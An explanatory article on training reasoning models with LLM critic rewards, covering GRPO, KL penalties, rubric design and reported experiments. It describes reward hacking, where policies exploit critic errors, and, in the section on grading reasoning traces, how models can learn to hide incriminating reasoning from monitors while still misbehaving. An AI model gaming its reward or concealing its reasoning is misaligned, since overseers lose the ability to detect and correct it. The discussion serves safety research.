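# Using an LLM critic to reward a model's reasoning, and how the reward goes wrong as the model changes

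## What it means to train a reasoning model on a critic's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output gets a score, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When a large language model (LLM) works through a problem, its output is a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps it writes before it answers) followed by the answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they use the same word for the distribution of outputs it produces at a given training step.

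The score can come from a second language model, the critic, also called a judge, verifier, guide model or generative reward model. The critic reads the policy's output, writes a criticism of it and grades it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A formula combines the grades into a single number, the critic reward. Often nothing else in the training loop measures the quality of the output, so the critic's mistakes shape the policy just as its correct verdicts do.

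### One training step

Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a fairly typical setup from a project named Rubrics as Rewards. The policy is Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and the critic is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One of the project's two training sets has about 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which another model wrote in advance using a reference answer.

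Each training step begins with a prompt. The policy responds to it several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the traces differ. The critic reads each trace alongside the rubric, writes a critique and grades the trace, and each trace gets one reward. The optimisation algorithm then uses these rewards to update the policy's weights.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Of the nineteen methods that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate, nine use GRPO or an extension of it. The "group" is the set of traces the policy wrote for one prompt. GRPO gives each trace an advantage: its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For n traces with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of trace i is

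Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose the critic gives four traces 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first trace more likely and the fourth less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

With this arithmetic, a critic's error matters only if it affects some traces' scores more than others. If the critic is too generous and adds 0.1 to all four scores, the advantages stay the same, but if it wrongly favours one trace over the others, that error changes the update. Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce the same advantages as the widely spaced scores above, so a tiny preference, which may be noise, affects the policy as much as a large one. The advantages are all zero only when the scores are all equal,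 and then, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the prompt contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty, explained below.

Standard GRPO applies a trace's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in that trace. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as giving every step uniform credit, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome. A muddled passage in a high-scoring trace is reinforced as strongly as the line that solved the problem.

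The update itself maximises, averaged over the group, a quantity of this form:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the trace under the weights now being adjusted, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The "clip" holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the gain from pushing a trace's probability much further in one update. The policy then generates new traces, and the cycle repeats many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That comes to about 5.3 million scored outputs. That run used fixed rules instead of a critic to score the outputs, but the loop is the same.

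### The KL penalty

The last term in the objective is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which *Compute as Teacher* (2025) explains is typically the model at the start of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single output, GRPO estimates it as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability of that output divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when both models give the output the same probability, about 0.19 when the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write it, and about 1.4 when the policy is ten times as likely. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

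*DeepSeekMath* gives the standard reason for using a KL penalty, which is to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. How much the penalty limits it depends on settings that vary widely. The DeepSeekMath run used a coefficient of 0.04. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, to leave room for exploration over a long run. The penalty in that run therefore applied to distance from a fairly recent version of the policy, and the policy could still move a long way in total. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, has no KL term in the table of algorithms in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

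The penalty also doesn't measure quality. It depends on how much the policy's writing differs from the reference model's, so a better proof and a better trick for fooling the critic receive the same penalty if they are equally unlikely under the reference model.

### Where the reward can come from

The simplest source of reward is a rule. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a set format, compared that answer with the known one, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. These rules take little compute and are hard to exploit, but they require a known answer or existing tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, "it is difficult to determine their correctness".

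A scalar reward model avoids that requirement. It is a language model whose final layer has been replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. Engineers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. It can score any text, including responses to questions with no known answer, but it gives no reasons for its score. DeepSeek trained one such model on 66,000 pairs to score helpfulness. In the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the engineers used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward from the scorer's errors rather than from better work. They used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, citing the same danger and the resources needed to retrain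 one.

A critic is also a learned model, but it writes a critique first and derives its score from that text. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that write first typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in direct comparisons on some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several candidate answers. Critics are slower and cost more to run, but a developer can read the critique to see why a trace scored badly, and can change the criteria by editing the rubric, without collecting new preference data.

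DeepSeek's objection still applies. Wolfe notes that LLM judges tend to favour longer responses and their own writing, and that they struggle to assess answers to problems they could not solve themselves. Wolfe also argues that detailed rubrics make scoring more reliable and so lower the risk of reward hacking. That seems plausible, but Liu and colleagues point to recent work in which policies exploited incomplete rubrics or imperfect verdicts to raise their rubric scores without a matching rise in overall quality.

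Critics are still used because rules cannot check some kinds of work. A medical explanation can reach the right diagnosis but omit the most important warning, a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and creative writing has no answer key at all. Human experts could judge such work, but not fast enough to score 512 outputs per training step. The practical options are a scalar reward model or a critic, and critics have become popular because their criteria are explicit.

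### The older meaning of "critic"

In classical reinforcement learning, "critic" means something else, and the two meanings now appear side by side. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value model or critic. At each point in a partly written output, this network estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO uses the estimate as a baseline, so an output that earns more than predicted gets a positive advantage. The value model only predicts the reward that another component will assign, without producing any text or assessing why a trace is good.

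GRPO drops this network and uses the group's average as the baseline. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that forecasting is especially hard for long reasoning traces, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Because the value model is also called a critic, *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO as eliminating the critic network, and Liu and colleagues classify it as "critic-free". A team can still use a critic-free algorithm to train on scores from a language model critic, which is a separate model. From here on, "critic" means the language model that reads, criticises and scores.

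An LLM critic provides the reward, so a poor one changes what the policy learns to do. PPO's value model serves mainly to reduce noise in the updates, and a poor one makes learning less stable or less efficient.

### Drift, critic change and misalignment

Policy drift is the change in what the policy writes as training proceeds. Training is meant to cause this drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero drifted a long way. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew much longer, and at one point it began using "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

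Critic change is a change in the scorer, whether in its weights, its prompt or its rubric. Sometimes engineers make it on purpose. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise the current policy, and tries a variant of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's fresh outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Once the scorer changes, rewards from before and after are no longer comparable: an average that climbs from 0.6 to 0.7 may reflect better traces or a more lenient scorer. With a fixed critic, one whose weights, prompt and rubric stay as they were, that second explanation drops out. (A fixed critic can still give one text slightly different scores on two readings if it samples its critiques at random. What stays constant is how likely each score is.)

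Reward misalignment is the gap between the critic reward and true quality on the outputs the policy currently produces. Measuring it takes a gold label, a more trusted verdict such as a checked answer, which the researchers keep out of the training reward. With critic reward r and true quality q on the same scale, the gap at training step t is

gap(t) = the average of r(y) − q(y) over the outputs y that the policy writes at step t

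A critic can be misaligned at step zero, before any drift, and drift can happen without making the misalignment worse. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an example from training runs on Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge whose scores estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared the rewards with an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run. The gap between the two stayed flat while the answers changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This is limited evidence, since it covers only one very small model on questions with known answers, but one example is enough to show that drift doesn't always lead to misalignment.

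With a fixed critic, neither r nor q in the formula depends on t, so when the gap grows, the growth must come from changes in the outputs the critic scores.

A critic might judge every answer correctly except that it accepts wrong answers ending with a claim to have double-checked the result. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and 2% of the policy's early outputs are wrong answers of this kind, the average reward is 0.02 too high. If training raises that share to 40%, the average reward is 0.40 too high. The critic's judgment of any given text has not changed, so re-testing it on a saved sample of early outputs would again show 98% accuracy.

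*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimising against a reward model fit to preference data shifts the distribution of responses, possibly towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, so good predictions on the old distribution don't guarantee good predictions on the new one. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe this as a move from interpolation to extrapolation, because the policy's outputs resemble the reward model's training examples less as the policy changes. An off-the-shelf LLM critic may never have had a dedicated training set of graded traces, but its developers will have tested it on some collection of outputs, and good results on that collection don't guarantee accurate scores for the changed policy's outputs.

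Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore depends on both the critic and the test set. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes that researchers have to judge a reward's reliability on the responses the policy generates during optimisation, and that the reward must distinguish better from worse responses to the same query. GRPO depends on this distinction because it compares each trace only with the others in its group.

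## Deciding what the critic scores: the answer, the reasoning or both

A critic can grade the policy's final answer, the reasoning behind it, or both. The choice matters because a right answer can come from unsound reasoning. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows two solutions to a geometry problem about a folding door made of rhombuses. The open door is 8 units wide and each rhombus takes up 0.4 units, so there are 20 of them. One solution simply divides 8 by 0.4. The other also gets 20, then halves it to 10, adds 1 to make 11, and ends by saying the number should be 20. If the reward depends only on the answer, both solutions get full marks, and training reinforces the confused reasoning as strongly as the correct derivation.

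Conversely, a trace may set up the problem correctly but have an arithmetic error in the last line. Answer-only scoring gives it zero, the same as a trace based on a misunderstanding of the question.

### Five scoring rules applied to the same traces

Let a be the answer score, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let s be the critic's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. Suppose the policy writes four traces for one problem. The table uses invented scores to show the reward for each trace under five rules, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

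| Rule | Formula | Right answer, sound reasoning (s = 0.9) | Right answer, faulty reasoning (s = 0.3) | Wrong answer, mostly sound reasoning (s = 0.8) | Wrong answer, poor reasoning (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | a | 1.00 (+1.00) | 1.00 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Reasoning only | s | 0.90 (+1.15) | 0.30 (−0.82) | 0.80 (+0.82) | 0.20 (−1.15) |
| Add | 0.5a + 0.5s | 0.95 (+1.36) | 0.65 (+0.40) | 0.40 (−0.40) | 0.10 (−1.36) |
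| Multiply | a × s | 0.90 (+1.63) | 0.30 (0) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.82) |
| Count reasoning only if the answer is right | a × (0.5 + 0.5s) | 0.95 (+1.33) | 0.65 (+0.60) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.97) |

Scoring only the reasoning makes the lucky answer less likely and the near miss more likely. That is attractive if the critic is accurate, but nothing ties the reward to getting the problem right. Adding the answer and reasoning scores keeps the lucky answer slightly ahead of the near miss, though this depends on the weights. In this example, the near miss scores higher if the answer gets less than a third of the weight. If the answer gets more than half, no wrong answer can outscore a right one, however badly the critic misjudges the reasoning.

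Multiplying gives every wrong answer a reward of zero. The lucky answer's reward happens to equal the group's average, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. The last rule also gives wrong answers zero, but it gives right answers at least 0.5, so a harsh critic can't remove all the credit for solving the problem.

The rules differ most on problems that the policy never solves. Suppose all four answers are wrong and the reasoning scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying, or counting reasoning only when the answer is right, gives four zeros and no learning signal. Adding gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This has the benefit of letting the policy learn from a hard problem, but what it learns now depends only on the critic's scores, and the advantages are as large as if those scores were the whole reward.

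When all four answers are right, adding, multiplying and counting reasoning conditionally produce identical advantages, because the rewards then differ only through s and GRPO rescales the differences. As the policy improves and more of its groups are entirely right, the critic's reasoning score therefore accounts for more of the update under any of these rules. Multiplying limits the critic's influence mainly where the policy still makes mistakes.

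Multiplying the answer score a by the reasoning score s also requires a reliable a. Without an answer key or tests, a critic would have to supply both scores, and a trace that inflates one may well inflate the other.

### Adding: AutoRubric

Jia and colleagues used the additive rule to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, on 38,870 problems. Each problem has its own checkpoints, about 3.5 on average, drawn from steps that recur in the policy's own successful attempts. The reasoning score is the fraction of checkpoints that the trace meets. The critic, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, compares the trace with the checkpoints but isn't given the image. This keeps the compute needed for grading low, but the critic can't detect that the policy has misread the image unless a checkpoint covers the misread detail.

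The evaluation reports two kinds of accuracy. Standard accuracy counts right answers. Strict accuracy counts a right answer only if a separate judge model finds that the reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the stated answer. These are the averages over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training reward | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Right answers the reasoning doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
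| None (the original model) | 49.04 | 45.24 | 3.80 |
| Answer only | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| Answer plus a judge's score, no checkpoints | 53.11 | 49.43 | 3.68 |
| Answer plus checkpoints (AutoRubric) | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |

Training on answers alone raised standard accuracy by almost five points but strict accuracy by less than two, so much of the apparent improvement came from answers that the policy's own reasoning didn't support. Adding checkpoints raised standard accuracy by a further 1.5 points and strict accuracy by a further 6.2. Training with a judge but no checkpoints made the reasoning more consistent, though it produced slightly fewer correct answers than training on answers alone. On this evidence, scoring the reasoning mostly improves the reasoning. The effect on answers is smaller and depends on how the critic scores the reasoning.

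Jia and colleagues also varied the share of problems that had checkpoints. Both measures improved over answer-only training even when only 20% of problems had them, and kept improving as the share rose to the full 67%.

Strict accuracy checks that the reasoning and the answer agree, but not that the steps are valid. The muddled door solution could plausibly pass, because its last line of reasoning says 20. The team also wrote checkpoints only for problems where more than three of eight attempts had succeeded, so the hard problems have none. AutoRubric therefore provides little evidence about using reasoning scores where the policy nearly always fails, which is where the additive rule could in principle help most. Running the critic also made each training step about 40% longer.

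### Multiplying by usefulness: TraceLift

A reasoning trace can read well without helping to solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure that help directly. Its method, TraceLift, uses two models. The policy is the planner, which writes reasoning about a problem. The executor, a second model with frozen weights, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the program or the answer. Tests or an answer key then check the result.

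To find out what a plan contributes, the training program runs the executor three times with the plan and three times without it. The uplift, u, is the success rate with the plan minus the success rate without. The reward is

R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × s × u

where V is 1 if the executor's output passes and 0 if it fails, and s is a score for the quality of the reasoning. Suppose the executor succeeds once in three tries alone and every time with the plan, so u is 2/3. A plan with s = 0.9 earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, while a plan with s = 0.3 earns 0.6. If the executor does equally well without the plan, u is zero and good prose earns nothing.

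Oddly, the formula gives a lower reward for a higher quality score when uplift is negative. With u at −1/3, the reasoning term is −0.15 for a plan scored 0.9 and −0.05 for a plan scored 0.3. One could argue that a persuasive plan deserves the larger penalty if it misleads the executor.

The score s comes from a scalar reward model trained on 6,000 problems, each with one good reasoning trace and several copies that contain a planted flaw, such as a missed edge case or an arithmetic slip. An LLM judge graded these traces on five criteria, and the reward model learned to reproduce the grades and to rank the good trace above the flawed ones. During training, the reward model sees only the problem and the reasoning.

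The main comparison is with an otherwise similar planner trained on V alone. TraceLift did better with all three models tested, by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on code and by 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics. To see which parts of the reward mattered, the team removed or replaced them in turn, using one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on code:

| Reward | Average over four code benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.49 |
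| Test results only | 52.28 |
| Test results + reasoning score, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Reasoning score × uplift, without test results | 52.69 |
| Test results + untrained LLM judge's score × uplift | 51.54 |
| Test results + trained scorer's score × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89 |

Adding the reasoning score to the test results did slightly worse than ignoring the reasoning. This is a reason to be cautious about the additive rule, although AutoRubric succeeded with it. The two projects used different tasks and scorers. AutoRubric's checkpoints were specific to each problem, while this scorer applies the same five general criteria to every program. I'd guess that specificity explains much of the difference in results, but no experiment isolates its effect.

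The untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted with the same rubric, gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged traces. A score that is nearly always 1 can't separate the traces in a group, so the reward reduces to test results plus uplift. That combination scored 51.54%, below test results alone, which suggests that uplift adds little without a quality score that distinguishes between traces. This judge was a small model, and a stronger one might have spread its scores more widely, so the comparison doesn't show that trained scorers beat LLM critics in general.

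Han and colleagues also checked whether the planner had just learned to write more. Its traces averaged 136 tokens near the end of training, compared with 166 for the planner trained on test results alone. AutoRubric's traces, however, grew longer than those from answer-only training. The AutoRubric team takes this as a sign of fuller reasoning, though a longer trace is also more likely to mention a checkpoint.

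The TraceLift runs lasted 600 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A gain at step 600 is good evidence that a policy can learn something useful from the reward, but only weak evidence about what it would learn from the same scorer over a much longer run.

### The case against grading the trace

Developers also read reasoning traces, or have another model read them, to look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought (another name for the reasoning trace), which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves this out. Researchers call this ease of monitoring "monitorability".

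Rewarding a model based on its reasoning trace can make the trace a less reliable record of what the model is doing. If a critic lowers the score because the trace mentions a shortcut, the policy can regain the reward by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. A critic that reads only the text may score both changes equally. OpenAI has found that models rewarded on the content of their reasoning can learn to omit incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave.

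A more accurate critic doesn't fully remove the problem, since even a perfect critic can grade only the reasoning the policy writes down. The damage may not appear in the accuracy figures, because a policy could solve more problems, with tidier reasoning, while its traces become less useful to the people monitoring it.

### What the laboratories do

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks should exist before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The stated purpose is to stop models from learning to evade monitoring.

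This is a recommendation, and OpenAI may not yet follow it in every training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence. In November 2026, the company said it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought but broke it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could see the model's reasoning in part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the traces. Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports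 that about 8% of chains of thought were exposed. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI investigated and found no clear harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the measure unchanged.

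Redwood Research mostly agrees with that conclusion, and judges that the investigation removes about 80% of the concern about the accident. The remaining doubt is about small or rare effects. The comparison of graders wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a 1% difference in their verdicts, and in a frontier training run, a 1% difference on 1.5% of the traces could still involve a lot of text. Redwood's rough guess is up to 1.5 billion tokens, assuming the whole run used ten trillion. If the policy had very occasionally written something alarming about its goals, and had lost reward only then, it could have stopped writing such things without visibly changing the monitorability measure. Redwood thinks this is unlikely. It also expects that such a model would probably still reveal an attempt at a damaging action in its trace, so the main loss would be early evidence about its goals.

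### Narrower ways to score reasoning

One reply to the objection is to score only the logic of the task. The critic checks whether the steps follow and support the answer, and gives no credit for sounding honest or well-intentioned. AutoRubric's checkpoints and TraceLift's criteria both roughly fit this description, and both improved accuracy. But their headline results cover accuracy and, for AutoRubric, agreement between reasoning and answer, neither of which measures monitorability. Scoring logic is also not fully separate from scoring intentions. A plan to hard-code the expected test outputs is both bad task logic and an admission of cheating, so a critic that grades plan quality will mark it down, and the policy again has a reason not to write it.

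A related proposal is to reward only basic legibility, for example by penalising a policy that starts to use words with strange meanings of its own. The aim is to keep traces readable for monitors. So far the proposal rests on argument, and no training result supports it.

Others point out that a small amount of grading may do little harm. In several OpenAI experiments, various amounts of training pressure did not change the trace properties being studied, such as how confident the trace sounded. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading did in any model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but notes that rare statements about a model's goals might respond to training at a different speed. The result is reassuring about accidents that affected a small share of the traces, but not about AutoRubric's reward, which deliberately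 grades the reasoning on most problems throughout training.

Scoring a submitted explanation fits OpenAI's guideline best. The policy reasons in a trace that no grader reads, then writes a separate account of its solution, and the critic grades only that account. This suits proofs and medical explanations particularly well, because the explanation is what the user asked for. TraceLift comes fairly close, since its planner writes a document for another model to use. Its results show that rewarding such a document can improve the work. But the planner's document is also its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ungraded trace stays informative when a graded explanation follows it.

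The trace might still be affected even if the critic reads only the explanation. Redwood notes that reinforcement learning on outputs alone has been observed to change the chain of thought, and that models trained on text from earlier models may inherit flaws in those models' reasoning. It thinks either effect plausibly influences monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading does, and warns against treating a ban on grading traces as sufficient. To measure how much protection the separation gives, a team would have to train the same policy twice, once with the critic reading the trace and once with it reading only the explanation, and compare accuracy and monitorability.

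## Writing the rubric and turning a critique into a reward

Training requires a numerical reward, whether the critic reads the policy's trace or only a submitted explanation. To get this reward from the critic, the developers have to write criteria, weight them, decide what else the critic may read, and choose a rule that converts its verdicts into that number. The rule is the simplest part, and understanding it first makes the other choices easier to follow.

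### The reward formula

A common rule is a weighted average. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and the critic gives the trace a score sₖ between 0 and 1 on that criterion, the reward is

r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where Σ means a sum over all the criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with 5 criteria and prompts with 20 share a scale. It has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because all the traces in a group share one rubric and the division by the standard deviation cancels any common factor.

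An example rubric for a proof has four criteria: the steps follow from one another (weight 4), the setup matches the problem (3), the proof covers the special cases (2), and it ends with a clear conclusion (1). The policy writes four proofs. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the critic makes one mistake.

| Trace | Scores | Reward | Advantage | Reward if the critic misreads D | Advantage if the critic misreads D |
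|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | +1.27 | 1.0 | +1.61 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 | +0.35 | 0.8 | −0.23 |
| C | 0.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | −0.12 | 0.7 | −1.15 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.4 | −1.50 | 0.8 | −0.23 |

D has a sensible setup and a confident conclusion, but its steps don't follow. If the critic mistakes them for sound reasoning and credits D with the first criterion, the training signal changes for the whole group. D's reward doubles and its advantage rises from −1.50 to −0.23. B's score stays the same, but its advantage falls from +0.35 to −0.23, so the update now makes a sound proof less likely. C, which was nearly neutral, becomes the trace that training discourages most, although its reasoning is better than D's.

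### Writing the criteria

Some teams apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt, while others write separate criteria for each. Separate criteria take more effort to write but can name the exact fact or step that a good answer needs. Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that smaller critics need this precision more than larger ones do. They also warn that a policy can satisfy the wording of a vague criterion without doing the work, for instance by saying that it has ensured safety.

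*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write a rubric for each prompt, following a list of rules. Each criterion should test one thing, so "identifies Washington as the first president and says he served two terms" becomes two criteria. Each criterion should also contain the answer. "Says the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "names the capital of Canada" because the critic doesn't have to know the capital. Criteria shouldn't overlap, or the policy will lose points twice for one mistake.

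Another rule is that a response should typically fail about half the criteria. A criterion that every trace meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. Deleting the second criterion in the proof example would leave every advantage unchanged, even though it has a weight of 3, because all four traces meet it. A criterion that no trace meets has no effect either. How well a rubric distinguishes between traces therefore depends on the policy it is grading, so some developers revise their rubrics during training.

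### Criteria from observed mistakes

A plain judge gets only a question and a trace, so it has to identify the possible errors itself. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) give the critic a list of errors that models have made on similar problems.

Building the rubric starts with traces that reached wrong answers. An LLM compresses each trace to the steps that affected the answer, since a model may try a bad idea and abandon it without harm. The LLM then compares the compressed trace with the correct solution and records what went wrong. Each rubric entry has a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognising the error. The rubrics for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering each contain 234 to 296 entries. To grade a new trace, the critic picks the keywords that seem relevant and checks only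 the errors filed under them. If any error applies, it marks the trace wrong.

The first experiment tested whether this helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognise wrong traces. The acceptance rates below follow from the team's reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong traces rejected and the share of right traces accepted.

| Subject | Wrong traces rejected: plain judge | Wrong traces rejected: error rubric | Right traces accepted: plain judge | Right traces accepted: error rubric |
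|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12% | 63% | 100% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 61% | 92% | 56% |
| Chemical engineering | 78% | 83% | 58% | 60% |

On coding and mathematics, the plain judge accepted nearly everything. The rubric made it far stricter, but in mathematics it also rejected 44% of the correct traces. Some of these rejections probably happened because any single error fails a trace. If the critic checks for 20 errors and has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, it will reject about a third of flawless traces.

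The improvement also depended on the model and the subject. When Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the rubrics, balanced accuracy rose on mathematics and chemical engineering but fell from 63% to 54% on coding. On philosophy and psychology questions, Claude did no better with a rubric than without one. Even on the traces from which the rubric's errors were drawn, Claude with the rubric caught at most 66% of the incorrect traces, so including an error in the rubric doesn't guarantee that the critic will spot it.

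In the second experiment, the team used the verdicts as rewards to train Qwen3-4B. The critic was Amazon's Nova Lite. Here are the results on 340 validation problems in mathematics:

| Training reward | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5.5 |
| Plain judge | 10.5 |
| Judge with error rubric | 15.2 |
| Answer checking | 16.1 |

The rubric closed most of the gap between the plain judge and answer checking, but in these figures it was still about three problems behind, although Weir and colleagues describe it as beating answer checking. It came out ahead, at roughly 19.9%, only after they added a penalty for very short traces. They report no answer-checking run with the same penalty, so those two results aren't directly comparable.

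Each of these scores is the best its run reached at any check during training. Choosing the best check inflates every method's score and requires gold labels. The team also says the rubric needed less than 20% as many gold labels as answer checking. That figure apparently leaves out the 1,600 problems with reference solutions that every version had trained on beforehand.

On coding, the policy trained with the rubric solved 2 of 80 problems and the one trained with the plain judge solved none, a difference too small to show which is better. The rubric-trained policy did produce more patches that ran without an error, 16 compared with 2. The team did not train a coding policy by checking answers because running the tests during training would have cost too much.

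### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

An error list helps the critic reject bad traces. *Chasing the Tail* focuses on the top of the scale, where a rubric may give two answers the same high score even though one is clearly better.

The argument starts from the objective of maximising reward minus β times the KL penalty. In the ideal solution, the trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose the critic's scores for the original policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the true quality of responses that the critic scores u, the trained policy's average quality is

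∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential gives high scores much more influence. With β at 0.1, training boosts a response scored 1.0 by 148 times as much as one scored 0.5. About 63% of the trained policy's outputs are responses from the top tenth of the original scores, and under 1% are from the bottom half. Grading mistakes among low-scoring responses hardly matter, because the trained policy rarely writes those responses. The team calculates that a critic that ranks the top 10% correctly can come close to the best possible result at moderate KL, even if it misgrades the rest.

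The u in this formula is the critic's score, so a poor answer that the critic wrongly puts at the top falls where scores have the most influence. It does more damage than two excellent answers in the wrong order. The derivation also assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores. Real critics don't do this, so the precise percentages are illustrative, but high scores have more influence even without that assumption.

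The practical method is to compare strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone, the critic scores a pool of answers from other models, and GPT-4.1 then reads the top two and revises the rubric to capture what distinguishes them. This can be repeated with new pairs. In one medical example, both answers diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and both earn 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric includes a criterion for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers does. With this and other changes, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. (The revision also added 3 points for avoiding an incorrect main diagnosis, which overlaps with the 3 points for giving the correct one.)

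To test the method, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the critic. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" answers come from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set comes from 16 models. The first column of figures shows how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preference between two relatively strong answers, with ties counted as failures. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B on health questions. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

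| How the rubric was made | Agreement on strong pairs (%) | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 40.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 42.2 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 45.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 49.2 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

One great pair did better than one good pair on all three measures, and this is the cleanest comparison because the number of revisions is the same. Four pairs did better still, although that could be partly due to the extra rounds of revision.

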